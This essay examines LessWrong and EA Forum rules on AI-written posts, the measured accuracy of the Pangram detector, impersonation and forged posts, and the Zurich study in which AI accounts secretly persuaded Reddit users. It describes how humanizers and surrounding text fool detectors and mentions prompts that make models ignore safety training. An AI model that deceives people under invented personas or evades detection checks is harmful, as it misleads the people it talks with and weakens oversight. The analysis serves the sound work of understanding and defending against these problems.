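LessWrong's 2025 policy let established users get help from a model if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the post. As a rough guide, they had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice, the condition about style amounted to a ban on AI writing. The moderators enforced it fairly consistently against new users and, by their own account, "very inconsistently" against established ones.

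In March 2026 LessWrong introduced a rule that authors must put "LLM output" in a labelled block that names the model (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots). Text counts as LLM output if a model wrote it, even if a person edited it afterwards, or if a person wrote it and a model substantially edited it. The moderators' only explanation of "substantially" was "We'll know it when we see it." Code doesn't count, and neither do light edits or facts and arguments that the author found with a model's help, as long as the wording is the author's own.

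The site automatically rejects a post if the text outside the blocks scores above a threshold on its detector. The rule now applies to established users as well as new ones, and the moderators said they would also lower the threshold. A note on the older policy bars first-time posters from submitting any AI text.

The moderators' main reason was that a model's text isn't the testimony of the person who posts it. They added that a model asked to edit a draft often changes its meaning, and that authors tend not to notice. One moderator was worried about filler, because posting something implies that each statement in it is worth a reader's time, and a model's filler isn't, even when it's true.

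The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary disclaimers, while people who posted low-effort generated text claimed to have edited it heavily. Since 3 July 2026 the forum has run new posts through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and labelled them automatically. The labels are "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" and "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label. Authors can see their label before publishing, and can dispute it by emailing the moderators or reporting their own post.

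A false alarm therefore keeps a post off LessWrong until a moderator steps in, whereas on the EA Forum the post appears on time but with an accusation attached.

According to its director, Cohen, the social science preprint server SocArXiv stopped taking most papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025, to relieve its moderators and give them time to write a policy. The moderators now rely on their own judgement and "will not defer to automated systems".

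### Who finds the rules hard

The LessWrong rule is hardest on newcomers. An established author whose post the detector rejects can message a moderator who knows their work, but the moderators don't know a newcomer. Putting the AI text in labelled blocks doesn't help newcomers much either, since the moderators warn that they probably won't approve a new user's post made up largely of such blocks.

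Many newcomers also want strict rules, though. One daily reader of the EA Forum wanted to give new users a chance but complained of having to dig for their posts among generated ones. Another user, who works more than 60 hours a week and writes slowly, replied that the choice is often between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it at all. Both problems harm outsiders, and a forum can't remove one without making the other worse.

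People who write English as a second language have a similar problem. LessWrong advises them to write the post in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation, which the moderators say usually doesn't trigger their detector. But according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 excludes AI translations from what the detector is meant to judge. A moderator should therefore ignore the score if the author can produce the original.

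The EA Forum's guidelines allow non-native speakers to have a model redraft a whole post if they include a note saying so. The automatic label then marks the post as AI-written, which is accurate for the wording but may be unfair to the ideas.

The researcher who dictates drafts and has a model turn them into prose pointed out that, as written, the LessWrong rule would cover several of his popular posts. The moderators said it didn't, since transcription followed by light editing needs no block, and the four posts he linked all scored 0 on their detector. They consider it fine for a model to suggest changes to a few scattered sentences, but not to rewrite several in a row or add paragraphs. The standard is usable, but authors had to read the comments to learn it.

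Labelled blocks also work only when people and models write separate passages. One commenter objected that good mixed writing almost never divides that way, and another proposed separate labels for transcribed, edited, drafted and mixed text. A moderator agreed that the blocks don't fit every case, but worried that more categories would confuse people. How text is labelled matters to authors because some readers skip anything with an AI label.

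### False accusations per 1,000 posts

Pangram is a neural network that its developers trained on examples of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. To push false alarms towards zero, they repeatedly look for human texts that it wrongly flags and add them to the training data. The EA Forum's moderators called it "remarkably accurate", but they were judging it against their own impressions. A better test uses texts written before ChatGPT's release, which are almost certainly human, so any flag can be counted as a mistake.

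Four recent studies did this:

- Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used application essays to a US master's programme from 2020 to 2022.
- Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2015.
- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used blog posts, fiction and scientific writing by 99 authors.
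- Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used random web pages from before 2022.

The last column gives the number of false accusations to expect if 1,000 people each posted something they had written entirely by themselves.

| Test | Pangram version | Human texts flagged | Per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isley and colleagues, "AI" verdicts only | 3.1 | 0 to 0.1% a year | 0 to 1 |
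| Isley and colleagues, "mixed" verdicts included | 3.1 | 1.4 to 2.8% a year | 14 to 28 |
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | 0 of 306 | 0 |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 |
| Visokay and colleagues, "mixed" verdicts included | 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 0.1 |

Despite these zeros, the true rate could be as high as about 10 per 1,000 for Karr and colleagues and 6 per 1,000 for Epoch AI, at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as in the audit of signatures. Only 165 of Epoch AI's passages came from blogs, the closest match to a forum post, and for those alone the upper limit is 18 per 1,000. Pangram gave Visokay and colleagues free credits, though they say it had no influence on their work. Karr and colleagues thank the company for the use of its software.

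Even so, Pangram rarely labels a post written without AI as "AI", probably about one in 1,000 such posts or fewer. A "mixed" verdict is much less reliable, at least in the older version. Version 4 made almost no such mistakes on web pages, but nobody has published a test on posts from LessWrong or the EA Forum. Neither forum has published the exact scores at which it acts.

Prolific authors are more likely to be falsely flagged than these rates suggest, because their work is checked many times. In 2022 Pangram flagged 2.8% of the admissions essays as AI or mixed, but each applicant wrote about five, and 11.9% of applicants had at least one flagged, close to the 13% expected if errors were independent. If errors were also independent across Larch's 40 posts, the chance of at least one false "mixed" verdict would be 43% at the lowest yearly rate and 68% at the highest. Counting only "AI" verdicts,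 it would be about 4%. One "Partly AI-written" label in a long record should therefore count for very little.

A forum could also save money by running a smaller model that Pangram's developers released for free, but the savings wouldn't be worth the errors. In the test by Visokay and colleagues, that model wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The second figure doesn't measure how the model treats non-native writers, since a page could count as mixed because of a foreign-language menu, and repeated site templates may have caused many of the errors.

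A well-known 2023 study found that detectors were biased against non-native writers. Isley and colleagues found no sign of this bias among international applicants or those who took an English test. Their main detector was GPTZero, so their result is only indirect evidence about Pangram.

### Polished drafts cause most of the disputes

Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of them after Karr and colleagues had a model polish them. It flagged 80% of the polished abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The prompt asked for better prose that sounded more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar, but the claims and findings still came from people.

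Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts. People write 800 of them without AI and draft another 100 themselves before having a model polish them. Models write the last 100 from a short prompt. With "AI" verdicts only, the check would produce roughly these flags:

- Written without AI: 1 of 800.
- Polished by a model: 64 to 80 of 100.
- Written by a model: nearly all 100, since Pangram caught all 297 such passages in Epoch AI's test.

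With this invented split, about two in five flags would fall on AI-polished drafts and fewer than one in 100 on posts written without AI. Whether a flag on a polished draft is a false accusation depends on the forum's rule. Under LessWrong's rule, most of these flags would be correct, because substantial editing by a model counts as LLM output. But readers would still be wrong to conclude from the flag that the author contributed no ideas.

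Detectors also mistake AI text for human writing, which helps forgers. When Epoch AI gave models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations overall and 25% of those in scientific writing. It missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Karr and colleagues ran their AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a program designed to defeat detectors, and fewer than 4% were still flagged. They didn't check whether the results still made sense, and readers of a technical forum might notice any that didn't. But the person most likely to be flagged is an honest author who polished a draft with AI and didn't think to hide it.

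The verdict on a passage can also depend on the text around it. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer reports that Pangram labeled AI text as human when he placed it inside human writing, and human text as AI when he placed it inside AI writing. He gives no error rate, and Pangram could still have a very low one on ordinary posts. But someone who wanted to discredit Larch could paste a genuine paragraph into generated text and share a screenshot of the result.

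Relying on human judgement instead would probably produce more false accusations. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were more likely AI than human, GPTZero classified about a third as human. Moderators who read generated posts every day are probably better than admissions officers at recognizing them, but in 2025 a LessWrong moderator warned that new models were making this a lot harder.

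A sensible forum would use the detector to select posts for a person to review, and that person would decide what happens to them. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation of the work. LessWrong's editor saves revisions automatically, so an author who drafts there has a revision history to show. But the editor also lets AI agents type directly into a draft, so even a long revision history doesn't prove that a person wrote the post.

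The detector is nearly useless for checking whether Larch_2's retraction is genuine. The real Larch might have used a model to write it, which could trigger a flag, and a forger could have avoided a flag by using a humanizer or writing it by hand.

### Sock puppets and persuasion

The best-known confirmed impersonations near the alignment field are crude. People added false signatures to the 2023 pause letter, and in 2012 someone registered Gwern's name on another site to extort money. Neither involved a forged technical argument like Larch's retraction. A good forgery might never be discovered, so the crudeness of these cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

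The clearest evidence that AI accounts can sway a discussion comes from Reddit. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as invented people, including a trauma counsellor, a male rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the other user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts.

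Users in r/changemyview award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones, and no user said they suspected that AI had written them. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

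The harm to the people in those threads is documented, since they confided in and argued with someone who didn't exist, but the size of the persuasive effect is less certain. The human comments used for comparison included casual remarks by people who weren't trying very hard, and the AI accounts could claim whatever experience suited the argument. Users of that forum have also volunteered to have their minds changed.

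Nobody has documented a similar operation on an alignment forum, but the fear of one is reasonable because the trick that worked on Reddit would carry over easily. An account could write "I work at a lab and we hit the same bug", and readers would be no more able to check that than they were with the trauma counsellor. AI-text detectors would be least reliable here, because most comments are short and Visokay and colleagues note that detectors do worst on short texts.

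A forum can lower the risk without identifying anyone. Moderators could ask users to give little weight to a personal claim from a new account unless someone the readers know can support it. They could also hide vote totals for the first day, so early votes from false accounts have less influence on later readers.

### Genuine statements dismissed as fakes

Once people know that convincing fakes are possible, someone can disown a real statement by calling it fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded remarks by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance system might be deepfakes. The judge found this argument troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the remarks under oath.

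In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in 2024, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians keep more support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation. They did when people had read about the scandal, but not when people had watched a video of it. False denials may therefore also work on forums, where nearly everything is text.

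If Larch tried the same excuse, a timestamped signature would weaken it. For an unsigned post, the remaining evidence is the account's login records, which only the moderators can see.

A milder version of this problem can occur without anyone lying. The admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for the essays' quality and whether GPTZero classified them as AI-written. Since many of those suspicions were probably wrong, some applicants apparently lost marks for sounding like a chatbot. A forum post can suffer in the same way if readers decide after two paragraphs that it is AI-written and stop reading.

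Labels may make this worse. When the newsletter platform Substack built Pangram into its site, letting any user scan a piece of writing, 404 Media quoted a writing coach who feared that "All it takes is one false accusation" to ruin a writer's reputation almost permanently. The quote doesn't show how often this happens, but a forum can limit the damage with little effort by removing a mistaken label as publicly as it added it, and by not accepting "this looks like AI" as a sufficient reply to an argument.

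### Closed doors

Some of the barriers to outsiders are documented. SocArXiv turned away papers for three months because of their topic. arXiv requires most newcomers to find an endorser, and LessWrong won't accept AI text in a first post. These rules certainly exclude some people, but nobody knows how many of them had something worth saying, because a forum can't count posts that people never wrote.

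Doing nothing would also shut newcomers out. A reader who opens ten posts by strangers and finds that nine are generated filler will stop opening them. On a site that already gets many generated submissions, strict rules on first posts probably do less harm than doing nothing, provided someone reads the appeals. A forum could also let newcomers start with a short comment or a replication of someone else's result. Either is easier for moderators to judge than a long essay and gives the newcomer a record.

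### What happens to pseudonyms

Neither LessWrong's March rule nor the EA Forum's July policy requires a legal name. So far the pressure on pseudonyms has come from elsewhere, such as the video calls that *Science* reportedly requires of journalists. No forum has copied that yet, but one that had suffered a damaging impersonation might well do so, and people like Larch would then have to choose between staying anonymous and posting there.

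LessWrong's rule on LLM output already conflicts with using a model to hide one's writing style. If Larch had a model paraphrase every post for this purpose and signed the results, each post would count as LLM output, and Larch would have to put the whole text in labelled blocks that some readers skip.

The ban on AI text from first-time posters is especially hard on an employee of an AI laboratory who opens a new account to report something, because the employee has to write in a style that colleagues, or a model, might recognise. Moderators could solve this with a narrow exception. The employee would tell them privately why a model rewrote the post, and they would publish it with a note that a model had disguised the writing style at the author's request. The employee would have to trust the moderators not to keep the original.

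### Claims that don't need an author

Some claims can be written so that they are just as good coming from a stranger, a forger or a model. Forums can rely less on authentication by encouraging people to write their claims this way where they can.

**Proofs.** Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. If Lean accepts a proof, nobody needs to trust the person who wrote it. Someone still has to check that the theorem is stated correctly. Suppose a post announces a proof that any monitor meeting a certain standard misses no attacks, and the Lean file contains this:

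```
theorem monitor_is_safe (missed : Nat) (h : missed < 0) :
    missed = 0 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero missed)
```

Lean accepts the theorem. Here `missed` is the number of attacks that got past the monitor, and `h` is the assumption that the monitor meets the standard. The standard requires fewer than zero missed attacks, which is impossible, so the theorem is true only because it applies to no monitor. The same assumption would also "prove" that the monitor missed a million attacks. In a real file, the impossible condition could be spread over twenty definitions.

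A reader should therefore check the definitions and the final statement against a simple example that ought to satisfy them. The command `#print axioms monitor_is_safe` lists everything the proof assumes, including any step the author left unproved. Even a correct theorem is about a mathematical description of a monitor, so somebody has to judge whether real monitors fit that description.

The claim that an attack on a model works is the easiest kind to check, since finding an attack can take weeks but trying it takes minutes. If someone posts a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety training, readers can run it, although a dangerous prompt should go to the developer before it is posted. The post has to name the exact version of the model, because an attack may stop working after an update.

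An experiment takes more work to check. Readers need the code, the data, the model version and the settings, and they should run the experiment several times, since the author may have reported the one run out of ten that worked. Rerunning the code will also reproduce any bug in it, but if Larch_2's retraction identifies the faulty line, a reader can correct it, repeat the experiment and see whether the original conclusion still holds.

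**Forecasts.** Anyone can score a forecast once the result is known. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives ten events an 80% chance and sees eight of them occur scores 0.04 on each of those eight and 0.64 on each of the other two, an average of 0.16. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

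Ten forecasts are too few to show that a stranger can be trusted. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right, so among 20 new accounts that only guessed, at least one would probably look like an expert. Forecasters also have to publish their forecasts before the results are known, and the forum has to count all of them.

### Claims that rest on the source

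Other claims are worth little without a source. If someone writes that their laboratory skipped a safety test before a release, readers can't check this by rerunning an experiment. They need to know that the person works there, was in a position to see it and has no reason to lie. A ring signature or a proof of a work email address can show that the person works there without revealing their name. For the other two, readers need documents, a second source who didn't hear it from the first, or a journalist who knows who the person is.

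LessWrong normally requires AI agents to work with a person who vouches for the result. But an agent may post alone if it has information that isn't widely known and believes, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. The moderators had in mind something like a secret model more capable than any the public knows about. Such a post would be hard to authenticate, because the model would have no colleague to vouch for it and anyone can write a post in its name. Readers could act on the post only if it contained something they could check, such as a result that no public model could produce.

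Claims of personal experience, such as having tried a method on three other models and given up, are weaker still, though they may save other researchers a month of work. The Reddit experiment succeeded with claims like these. Authors can strengthen some of them by publishing the failed runs, which takes little effort if they still have the files.

### Arguments that only cost time

Much of alignment research consists of conceptual arguments, such as a reason to expect that a certain training method will produce deceptive models. Readers can in principle judge these on their merits, whether the author is a professor, Larch or a chatbot, but in practice they have to decide which ones to read.

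The regular reader who complained about generated posts said the EA Forum gets 15 to 20 posts a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about three hours. Before chatbots, a long and fluent post at least showed that someone had spent an evening on it, but a model can now produce one in a minute.

Suppose one in 20 posts by strangers is worth reading, compared with one in two by authors the reader already respects. If the reader has time for six posts in an hour, choosing familiar names would yield three good ones on average, and choosing strangers would yield 0.3. Choosing by name is therefore sensible, even for someone who believes that arguments should stand on their own. This also explains why a forger would steal a name for an argument that doesn't formally need one.

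Unknown authors can help readers decide whether to read a post by using the first hundred words to state their conclusion, the main reason for it, and what would prove it wrong. Readers can have a model check for obvious errors first, though the author could have used the same model to remove them. A forum could also ask a few experienced members to read a random sample of strangers' posts each week and recommend the best ones. Reading ten posts at ten minutes each would take less than two hours, and the recommendations would come from people whose names readers already know.
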